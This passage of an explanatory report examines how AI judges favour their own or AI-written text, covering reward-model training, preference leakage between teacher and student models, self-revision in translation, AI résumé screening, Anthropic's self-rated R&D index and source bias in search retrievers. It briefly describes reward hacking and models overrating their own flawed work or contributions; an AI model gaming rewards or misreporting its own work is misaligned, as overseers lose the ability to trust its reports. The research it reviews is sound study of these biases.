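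Now suppose answers in the other style are slightly better and deserve 0.70, while those in the judge's style deserve 0.68. The judge gives the answers in its own style 0.73, so training favours the worse answers. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the judge's bonus for its own style is larger than the true difference in quality.

However, adding the same bonus to every answer's score has no effect on training. If a model grades only its own answers and adds 0.05 to each score, the bonus cancels out. The HealthBench ratios therefore don't translate directly into harm from training. Self-preference affects training when it raises the scores of some competing answers more than others, either because the answers come from different models or because some are more typical of the judge's own writing.

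A judge's blind spots affect training more directly, because an error the judge overlooks can earn as much reward as a correct answer. Training then does nothing to remove the error. If GPT-5 graded its own code only by reading it, more than a third of the failed tests would count as passes. Developers can avoid this for code by running the tests, but they have no such option for tone or medical judgment.

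In the example above, only the model's style changes. The bias itself would grow only if the newly trained model became the next judge and favoured its own style more than the previous judge did. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task better. They predict that training would stop improving the model sooner and then make it worse. They didn't train any models to test this, and they list reward models as a subject for future work.

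### Favouring a model that learned from the judge

Li et al. tested part of this process by training student models on text that a judge had written. Developers often train models this way and then use the same judge to grade them, which can bias the grades. Li et al. call this bias preference leakage.

The researchers gave 30,000 prompts to each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained three copies of Mistral-7B as "students", one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, so that other models' answers wouldn't influence the students. The three original models then compared the students' answers to questions from two public test sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

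Their score compares two judges, A and B, and the student that each one taught:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A - m_A}{m_A} + \frac{w_B - m_B}{m_B}\right)$$

Here $w_A$ is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and $m_A$ is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 60%, or 20% above the average, so the score is 20%.

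| Judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li et al. conclude that the bias is widespread because it appeared in four of the six comparisons, but all four involved Gemini. The score only measures how far two judges disagree, so it can't show which one is biased. If the true result in the example were 40 to 60, Gemini would be right, all the bias would be GPT-4o's, and the score would still be 20%. In the actual results, Gemini may have caused most of the disagreement, or GPT-4o and Llama may each favour the other's students as much as their own.

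Li et al. ran a smaller test that did use human verdicts. In each comparison, one answer came from a student model, such as Vicuna, that had learned from GPT-4 or its relatives. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 picked the student's at a rate 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which it made the opposite mistake. This is better evidence that a judge can favour its students, although it concerns one old judge.

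Li et al. also looked for the effect on a real leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three sizes of Vicuna an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) did using human votes, and it ranked the GPT-4 judge one place higher. Li et al. call this a substantial impact, but differences this small between two leaderboards could easily have other causes.

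The judges couldn't identify their students' answers better than chance, so recognition probably isn't the cause of their bias. But a small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82% of the time, so the answers do carry traces of the teacher, and style seems to be one of them. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

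### What has been measured, and what hasn't

Two further experiments by Li et al. come closer to the feedback loop. In one, the judge chose between two answers to each prompt, and the student trained on these choices instead of on the judge's own text. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The score was 5.2% overall (7.7% on one test set and 2.7% on the other), compared with 23.6% for students that had copied the judge's answers.

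This result is somewhat reassuring for developers who worry mainly about a judge's verdicts. But the experiment used one round of training with one student model, whereas reinforcement learning applies the judge's preferences repeatedly. The result also suggests that models acquire the features a judge favours faster by copying its text than by training on its verdicts, and many developers train models on both.

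In the other experiment, Li et al. had a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini write new answers, then trained a fresh Mistral model on them. The original judges still favoured this second model, with scores of 19.3% when the prompts were the same as before and 22.3% when they were different. The bias therefore carried over to the second model but didn't grow.

A spiral would require more than this, because here the judges stayed the same and their verdicts did not influence what the second generation learned. A direct test would let each newly trained model judge the next one and compare the judges' scores with human verdicts after every round. Scores that kept rising while the human verdicts stayed flat would be evidence of a spiral. So far, the evidence supports the steps in which judges can overlook their own failures and students can inherit features that a judge favours.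 The claim that these steps build on each other over many rounds is a prediction.

The link was weaker between related models. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the models that had written the training text, the score was 8.9%, and with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro it was 2.8%. Each new generation of judges may therefore favour the text of its predecessors less, which would slow a spiral. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

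### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

AI companies now also use their models to measure how much AI research the models do. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings.

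Claude is therefore judging its own contribution, for a company with a stake in the result. This is a conflict of interest, not a measured bias. None of the experiments above had a model read records of past work and decide who led it. Claude could overrate its own part or give people too much credit.

A small bias could still change the headline figure, because telling AL3 from AL4 takes judgment. Suppose 90% of the work is at these two levels, and the raters mistake one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 but never make the opposite mistake. If they reported that Claude led 26% of the work, the true figure would be about 19%.

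A constant bias probably can't explain most of the increase, because the same raters making the same mistake in February would have reported more than 1% then, unless less than a tenth of the work was at AL3. A bias that changed during those months could explain it, for instance if a newer model with a different standard rated the later work.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic named the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk, along with the lack of standard methods. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could rate a sample of the same records themselves, or remove Claude's name from the records and have another company's model rate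 them.

In November 2026, METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, based on benchmark scores, interviews and informal staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. People still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

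This broadly fits an index that puts most of the work at the collaborative level, but it doesn't validate the 26%. METR used different evidence, though some of it was also self-assessment. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic also redacted much of the review. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

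## What goes wrong in writing tools and hiring?

A writing tool can use the same model to draft, score and revise a text, so the model is scoring its own work. In hiring, an applicant may write a résumé with the same model that the employer uses to screen it. If the model favours its own writing, other applicants are put at a disadvantage.

### Scores that rise when the text doesn't improve

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a model keeps revising its own work. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated 400 sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. In each of ten rounds, the model listed the errors in its latest translation, wrote a new version and scored it. It kept the new version only if the score had gone up. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

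The models' scores for their own translations rose over the rounds. BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with one by a human translator, showed no matching improvement for GPT-4 or Gemini. A graduate student who marked a sample of the Yoruba translations by hand found none either. Going by the student's marks, GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by 8.1 points and its final versions by 14.6, and Gemini overrated its own by 9.6 and 17.6.

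One of the Yoruba sentences is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first draft described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the draft still described rats with diabetes. The human rater gave it −11 again, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

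Revision did help in some ways. Another program rated the later versions as more fluent and easier to understand. In a separate task, the models had to write a text using about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 used all of them in about 2% of its texts at first and about 20% by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster.

Some of this growth would happen even with an impartial judge. Because the procedure keeps a revision only when the score rises, it favours versions that the judge has overrated by chance. Suppose none of the ten revisions changes the quality, and the judge's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the 11 scores will then be about 6 points too high, which is close to the 6.5 points by which GPT-4's overrating grew. Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts has the same effect. When Llama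 2 7B did this with 32 of its own translations, the overrating was 20.9 points, compared with 8.75 for a single translation.

A test that starts with text from another system comes closer to showing favouritism. Xu and colleagues took translations from Madlad400, a dedicated translation system, and had each model reword them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations but judged their own rewordings more generously, even though BLEURT scores, which are based on comparison with a human translation, fell. Some of that drop may only reflect wording that had moved away from the human translation.

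These models are old, and there is little newer evidence on self-revision. Żatuchin describes a 2026 test by Guey and Bougault in which a program checked whether revised answers were valid. They found no self-preference in four mid-range model families, but the test could have missed an effect of up to 13 points. GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failed tests, which suggests that newer models still miss their own mistakes, at least in code.

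Someone who used such a tool on a cover letter would see the score rise and the sentences get smoother with each revision. The smoother sentences make the higher score easy to believe, but neither shows that the letter fits the job or that its claims are accurate.

Outside information helped much more than further scoring. Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 error reports from InstructScore, a program with access to the human translation. The reports listed the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. After two revisions, the human mark for the sentence about the mice had risen from −11 to −1. GPT-4 could evidently fix the errors once it had their locations.

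### The hiring experiment

An inflated score matters more when a model with the same preferences decides who gets an interview. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before AI writing tools became common. Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama, each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words. The rest of each résumé stayed the same.

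Each model then judged pairs of summaries for the same person, one written by the model itself and the other by the applicant or another model. It received only the two summaries, in random order, and had to pick the candidate with the stronger résumé.

Published figures for the preference over human summaries differ between versions of the paper. In the June 2026 revision, the preference is 67% to 82% for the six largest or most capable models, after adjusting for quality. It was 68% to 88% in an earlier preprint, and 68% to 92% in the two-page abstract that Xu, Li and Jiang published in October 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI ethics.

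These percentages are margins, not rates of choice. GPT-4o's 82% means that it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time if the two had the same measured quality. The adjustment comes from a regression that takes account of length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. If $\beta$ is the advantage that remains for the judge's own summary, in log-odds, the margin is

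$$\text{bias} = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{e^{\beta} + 1}$$

For GPT-4o, $\beta$ is 2.305, which means odds of about ten to one.

### Better wording or more information?

The new summaries often contained more information than the old ones. In one example from the paper, the applicant asks for a customer service job in their own summary and mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide and receptionist. A recruiter who saw only these two texts could reasonably choose the second. The regression doesn't count qualifications, so it can't fully remove this advantage.

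Xu, Li and Jiang ran a further test that shows the problem has limits. They told the models to polish the human summaries instead of writing new ones, and not to add or remove any information. The table gives the margins calculated from the coefficients in the June 2026 revision.

| Judge | Preference for its new summary over the human one | Preference for its polished version over the original |
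|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |

The preference fell by about two fifths for GPT-4o and Qwen, but by much less for most of the others. So extra information may explain a good part of the original result for some judges, but all six still strongly prefer the polished wording. Part of that preference may be warranted, since the polished versions may be clearer. Some models also did not follow the instructions. In a sample from the paper, a small Llama model rewrote an applicant's ability to build rapport with clients as long-term relationships that support business objectives.

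### One model against another

The preference was much weaker when both summaries came from models. Before any adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to Llama 3.3 70B's by 69 points and to GPT-4o's by 28. After adjustment, those margins fell to about 16 and 12 points. Llama showed no clear preference for its own summaries over either other model's, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own by about 18 points.

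When the judges compared polished summaries, DeepSeek preferred its own versions to GPT-4o's by 23 points, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's, by 21. This looks more like shared taste than two judges favouring themselves. If DeepSeek's versions appealed to both judges by 22 points more, each judge would be favouring itself by only about one point. The same calculation gives about four points for Llama and GPT-4o, and seven for DeepSeek and Llama. By contrast, the same three judges preferred their polished versions to the human originals by 49 to 69 points.

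Human ratings provided another check, though a weak one. Xu, Li and Jiang recruited 18 people online and had three of them rate 30 pairs of summaries for each comparison, without telling them who wrote each summary. The raters could see the whole résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, whereas the AI judges had less information and were asked which candidate was stronger.

The earlier preprint uses these ratings to estimate bias between models. Only Llama showed a clear self-preference, of 12.9 points against GPT-4o. The preprint gives an interval of 12.4 to 13.4, which is far too narrow for 30 pairs, because changing one verdict moves a share by more than three points. For DeepSeek against Llama, the estimate was 20.4 points with an interval from −22 to 39, so there could be a large bias in either direction or none.

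### Simulated shortlists

Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to see how the preference could affect applicants. In each run, they entered five résumés twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the judge. The judge, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, then chose four of the ten entries for interview. They repeated this 30 times per occupation.

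Candidates with summaries written by the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. An even split would have given each kind of summary two places. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work.

The paper doesn't give the formula for these percentages. If 60% is the ratio between the two groups' chances, the judge's summaries took about 2.5 of the four places and the human ones 1.5. If it is the difference between the groups' shares of the places, the split was 3.2 to 0.8, which is much worse for people who wrote their own summaries.

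The simulation also had no summaries from other models, so it can't show that using the employer's model helps applicants more than using another model would. As before, the judge saw only the summaries, and the new ones drew on the full résumé. The prompt asked for the best fit for "the role" without describing any job. A real screening program would usually see each applicant's work history and a job description, so the summary should matter less.

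No real applicant won or lost an interview in this study, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The peer-reviewed abstract doesn't include the shortlists, and the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), where Jiannan Xu is a doctoral student, still called the full study a working paper in June. It is also uncertain how many employers screen this way. Xu, Li and Jiang cite surveys in which nearly 45% of job seekers had used generative AI on their résumés and 51% of companies used AI in recruitment, but the 51% figure covers much more than language models that compare résumés.

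### Two attempts to reduce the bias

Xu, Li and Jiang tried two remedies. They told the judge not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to look only at the quality of the content. Separately, they added two small models, Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, and let the majority decide. These are the margins over human summaries in the June 2026 revision:

| Judge | Before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
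|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it worked well only for Llama. Xu, Li and Jiang take the improvement as evidence that the instruction stops judges from recognising their own text. It may also have worked by making judges give less weight to polish, whoever wrote the text.

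The vote looks more effective, but most of its effect could come from adding noise. If the two small models voted at random, they would halve any main judge's margin in favor of its own summary. They would both back that summary a quarter of the time, both back the human one a quarter of the time, and split the other half of the time, leaving the decision to the main judge. If GPT-4o picks its own summary 91% of the time, the panel would pick it 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 70.5% of the time, and its margin over the human summary would fall from 82 points to 41.

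The small models probably did little better than chance. Llama 3.2-1B showed no preference for its own summaries, and the measured features of the summaries barely predicted its choices. The actual reductions were larger than half, which could happen if both small models tended to vote for whichever summary came first and so outvoted the main judge more often.

Adding random votes weakens a judge's good judgment as much as its bias. A judge that picks the better candidate 90% of the time would do so only 70% of the time if the decision went to a majority vote between it and two coin flips. The reported results cover only the bias, so they don't show whether employers would get a fairer judge or just a less accurate one.

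### A taste for AI-written text

The hiring experiment doesn't test whether GPT-4o would choose DeepSeek's summary over a human one as often as it chooses its own. If it would, the experiment's main result, a "self-preference" against people, is mostly source bias (a preference for AI-written text, whichever model wrote it).

*AI-AI Bias*, published in final form in PNAS in 2025, made this comparison outside hiring. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between a description written by a human and one written by any of the five, for 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The product prompt, as printed in the 2024 version, had the model choose which product to recommend to a client rather than judge the writing. Thirteen research assistants made the human choices without knowing which descriptions came from a model.

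| Item | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-3.5's version | Models choosing GPT-3.5's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The product results are the most convincing. The models wrote their descriptions from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, so the facts were roughly the same. People usually preferred the human version, while models strongly preferred the AI one. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which AI prose makes the product itself seem better.

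For papers, a well-written abstract may be fair evidence that the rest of the paper is well written, and people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts. For films, the models received only the title and year, so their summaries may have contained different facts from the human ones. The human comparison used only six assistants for each kind of item.

The preference wasn't limited to a model's own text. Żatuchin's reanalysis found almost no extra favour for a model's own descriptions. Żatuchin also checked which of the five judges favoured each model's text most. It was the model that wrote the text in only four of 15 cases, when chance alone would give three. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, showed no extra preference for each other's text either. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that the question bears on its business, but the data are public.

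This and the weak preferences between models in the hiring experiment suggest that applicants who write unaided are at a much greater disadvantage than those who use a different AI model from the judge. The extra facts in the AI summaries explain some of the hiring gap, and a general preference for AI wording probably explains much of the rest.

### Who gains and who loses

Interview places are limited, so an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another. Suppose ten equally qualified people compete for four interviews, and the judge makes anyone with an AI-written résumé 1.6 times as likely to get one as anyone without. Their chances then depend on how many of them use AI:

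| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% |
| 9 | 42% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | – |

The first applicant to use AI raises their chances by about 20 percentage points. When nine applicants use it, their chances are barely better than when nobody did, but the chances of the one who doesn't have fallen to 26%. Every applicant does better by using AI, whatever the others do. Once they all use it, their chances are back at 40%, and anyone who paid for a tool is no more likely to succeed than when nobody used AI.

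Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". It falls hardest on people who can't pay, but *AI-AI Bias* also counts it as an injustice to those who pay only to avoid being marked down. The product results suggest that a better tool gives a larger advantage, since the judges chose GPT-4's descriptions much more often than GPT-3.5's. When these models were current, ChatGPT offered GPT-3.5 for free and GPT-4 to subscribers. Free tools have improved a lot since then, so whether people can afford a good enough tool may now matter less than whether they know that using one helps.

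People who don't know a model will read their application have no reason to tailor it to one. Others may think it dishonest to have a machine describe them, or may follow an instruction not to use AI while their competitors ignore it. If judges strongly favoured their own model's text, applicants would also need to know which model each employer used, and people with contacts inside the company would have an advantage. The small margins between models suggest that not knowing the employer's model is a lesser problem for now.

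AI writing help can exploit a biased judge, but it can also help applicants in legitimate ways. Xu, Li and Jiang cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which it improved job seekers' résumés and led to more hires. With such help, someone who is good at a job but writes poorly, or is applying in a second language, may get a fair reading. Laurito and colleagues think AI text may do well partly because it lacks the signs of race, class or nationality that trigger older biases. If so, a tool could protect the applicants who use it from discrimination but leave others exposed.

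Employers can also lose, because a judge that rewards AI wording may pass over a stronger candidate who wrote a plain summary, and the employer would never see that candidate. When many employers use the same judge, the candidate may be rejected by all of them.

### The pressure to write alike

An applicant can easily tailor an application to an AI judge by asking a model for a draft, having it score the draft and revising until the score is high. As the translation experiment showed, that score is a poor guide to quality. But if the employer screens with the same model, or one with similar preferences, the score may still predict who gets through. The tool would then reward the applicant for changes that don't improve the application.

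Xu, Li and Jiang warn of "lock-in", in which a dominant model's preferred style spreads through the applicant pool over repeated rounds of hiring. They argue for this but don't measure it, and their shortlists cover only one round. Their samples do show how similar models' rewrites can be. When nine models polished the same summary by a customer service worker, four began it with "Results-driven" and eight added the word "professional", which the applicant hadn't used.

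If most applicants did this, employers would learn less about them from their summaries. A clumsy but specific sentence can show what someone cares about or how they think, and a model asked to polish it may replace it with one that fits thousands of other people. Employers would have to rely more on work history, tests and interviews, which take longer to assess than a paragraph.

Text written to appeal to an AI judge can also put off people who read it later. In the product experiment, a seller who switched from a human description to GPT-4's would have won over most AI shoppers but lost most human ones. Job applicants may face the same trade-off when a model draws up the shortlist and a person makes the final decision, although none of these studies tested the same résumé on both models and people.

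## What goes wrong in search and on information platforms?

People rarely look far down a list of search results, so a search engine's ranking determines which pages they read. If the ranking favours AI-written text, human authors lose readers even when their pages are just as useful. Most of the research on search concerns this general bias towards AI-written text, called source bias, rather than a model's preference for its own output.

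### How a search engine judges without a verdict

Older search programs match words, so a search for "car" can miss a page that only says "automobile". The best known of these programs, BM25, gives a page points for each word it shares with the query. Rare words earn more points, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before.

A neural retriever compares meanings instead. It usually starts from a small language model such as BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers, often 768 of them. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever makes one list for the query $q$ and one for the document $d$, multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

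$$s(q,d) = q_1d_1 + q_2d_2 + \dots + q_nd_n$$

The retriever then ranks the documents by this score. Its ranking has the same effect as a judge's choice, although the retriever never outputs a verdict or a reason.

Suppose the lists have only three numbers, and the query is (0.6, 0.8, 0.2). A human page with the list (0.5, 0.9, 0) scores 0.30 + 0.72 + 0 = 1.02. An AI rewrite with the same content but smoother prose has the list (0.5, 0.9, 0.3) and scores 1.08. If the third number reflects polish rather than subject matter, the rewrite ranks higher without being more relevant. In a real retriever, no single number has such a clear meaning.

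Many search systems add a second stage, in which a slower model called a re-ranker reads the query together with each of the top results and reorders them.

### The first evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and searched the combined collections.

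The researchers and some of their colleagues compared the two versions in 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which was which. They judged them equally relevant to the query in every pair of abstracts and in 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. An impartial search engine should therefore put each version first about equally often. The table shows how often a relevant text of each kind came first.

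| Search method | Abstracts: human first | Abstracts: AI first | Wikipedia: human first | Wikipedia: AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 26.7% | 21.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |

All three neural retrievers and a fourth, BERM, favoured the AI versions on both collections, by 2 to 13 percentage points. BM25 tended to favour the human versions, although it showed no difference at the top rank when ChatGPT rewrote the abstracts instead of Llama 2.

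Re-ranking made the bias worse. When the re-ranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results for the abstracts, the AI version came first in 39.7% of searches and the human version in 19.7%.

The human version often ranked close behind the AI one. On a measure covering the first five results, ANCE scored 37.7 for AI abstracts and 32.7 for human ones, a much narrower gap than for first place alone. The bias therefore matters most to someone who reads only the top result.

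### Does predictable text rank higher?

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for a language model to predict. This would explain source bias, because AI-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text.

To test the idea, they had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections, but they calculated it from the average for each temperature, which hides the variation between documents.

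Wang and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. They predicted each document's perplexity from whether a person or an AI wrote it, then used the predicted perplexity to explain the retriever's score. With only two kinds of author, this amounts to a simple ratio:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar s_{\text{AI}} - \bar s_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{AI}} - \bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

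Here $\bar s$ is the average score and $\bar P$ is the average perplexity. The ratio is negative whenever AI documents have higher scores and lower perplexity, whatever the reason for the higher scores. If a retriever gave short documents higher scores and the AI rewrites were shorter, the ratio would be negative even if perplexity had no effect.

The estimate was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, but statistically significant in only ten. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak.

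### Built in or learned?

A retriever usually trains first on unlabelled pairs of related texts, then on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. Most developers use a public collection called MS MARCO for the second stage. All four neural retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested had trained on it, so they couldn't tell from their results whether the bias came from neural search itself or from this training.

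*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) therefore compared four retrievers before and after MS MARCO training, using the same abstracts and Wikipedia passages. The table again shows how often a relevant text of each kind came first.

| Retriever and collection | Before: human first | Before: AI first | After: human first | After: AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
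| Contriever, abstracts | 27.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Contriever, Wikipedia | 23.5% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, abstracts | 5.3% | 20.3% | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| E5, Wikipedia | 33.2% | 19.7% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| AugTriever TQGen+, abstracts | 21.7% | 24.3% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| AugTriever TQGen+, Wikipedia | 7.7% | 21.8% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| AugTriever Hybrid All, abstracts | 24.7% | 22.7% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
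| AugTriever Hybrid All, Wikipedia | 10.6% | 28.4% | 8.7% | 9.2% |

Before training, human text was ahead in four of the eight rows, so neural search doesn't inherently favour AI text. After training, AI text was ahead in seven. Xion and Nejdl write that MS MARCO training consistently shifted rankings towards AI text, but three rows shifted towards human text, all of which had started with a large lead for AI text.

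Some of these figures come from retrievers that no longer searched well. The human and AI percentages add up to how often any relevant text came first, and for AugTriever Hybrid All on the abstracts, that total fell from 47% to 9%. Contriever is better evidence because Xion and Nejdl used its published, fully trained version, which found relevant text more often than before. The published version of E5 also favoured AI text on both collections.

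Other training data had different effects. After training on human passages from the Wikipedia collection, all four retrievers favoured human text when searching that collection. Contriever put human text first in 41.7% of searches and AI text first in 14.6%. When it trained on AI rewrites of those passages instead, it put human text first in 22.1% and AI text first in 36.7%. Training on the human-written abstracts gave mixed results.

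Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation by measuring how predictable the two versions of a passage were to each retriever. The more predictable version got the higher relevance score only about half the time, as expected by chance, and 42% of the time for Contriever on the abstracts. They measured predictability by attaching BERT's original word-predicting component to a retriever that had since changed. The two parts may no longer have worked well together, which would make the measurements noisy, and noise would also bring the result close to 50%.

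### What retrievers learn from relevant passages

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a larger test with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. They measured the share of the top five places that went to human text minus the share that went to AI text, weighting higher places more. The score ranges from −1 (all AI) to 1 (all human), and is −0.28 if the two kinds alternate with an AI text first.

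Five of the retrievers, trained mainly on passages marked as relevant, favoured AI text on all 14 collections. The preference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 combinations of retriever and collection. Results for the other eight retrievers were mixed. BCE, a general-purpose model, favoured human text on 12 collections, with scores as high as 0.64 on a set of climate claims. SimCSE, which had no relevance training, favoured human text on 13.

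Three retrievers that had no relevance training were then trained on MS MARCO. In 34 of 42 comparisons, they moved towards AI text. SimCSE's score, for example, went from 0.384 to −0.053 on MS MARCO's own passages. In the other eight comparisons, the retriever already favoured AI text and came to favour it less, which matches the exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's table. MS MARCO training seems to pull retrievers towards a modest preference for AI text, whatever their initial preference.

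Huang, Bi and colleagues offer an explanation. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will therefore score AI text higher, even if its training data contained none.

To test this, Huang, Bi and colleagues trained BERT three times, changing only the passages it learned to reject. When these were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, and so were similar in style to the correct ones, the average bias score was −0.023. When they were unmarked passages that closely resembled a match for the query, it was −0.109. The first retriever, which had the smaller bias, was also less accurate, so changing the rejected passages affected more than its response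 to style. They describe relevance training as a plausible contributor to the bias, but not its only cause.

Predictability can explain only part of the bias towards AI passages. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, accounted for at most roughly 0.1% of the variation in scores. Length doesn't explain the direction of the bias, because the retrievers trained for relevance still favoured AI passages after the researchers made them longer than the human ones.

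The evidence therefore suggests that the preference is learned, and that a retriever can learn it entirely from human writing. Training on MS MARCO is standard, so many search tools may have the same preference. However, commercial search engines also use signals such as links and clicks, and none of these experiments tested a complete commercial engine.

### When an AI rewrites the question

Word matching usually favours human-written text, so it looks like a safer choice. But in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this advantage depends on who words the query. They tested BM25 and three similar methods on eight collections. With human-written queries, human-written documents had the advantage in all 32 combinations of method and collection. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, the advantage shrank in every combination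 and reversed in 16.

These methods score a page higher when it shares words with the query. AI models tend to write "significant" where people write "important", and "typically" where people write "mostly". A query is therefore more likely to match pages written by the same kind of writer, whether human or AI.

For one of the methods, Huang, Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the average score:

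$$\text{average score} \le C - \text{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, P_D)$$

Here $P_Q$ and $P_D$ are the word frequencies of the queries and the documents, KL measures how far apart they are, and $C$ depends only on the queries. The maximum possible score rises as the two vocabularies get closer. In the experiments, the vocabulary gap predicted which kind of text each method favoured, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

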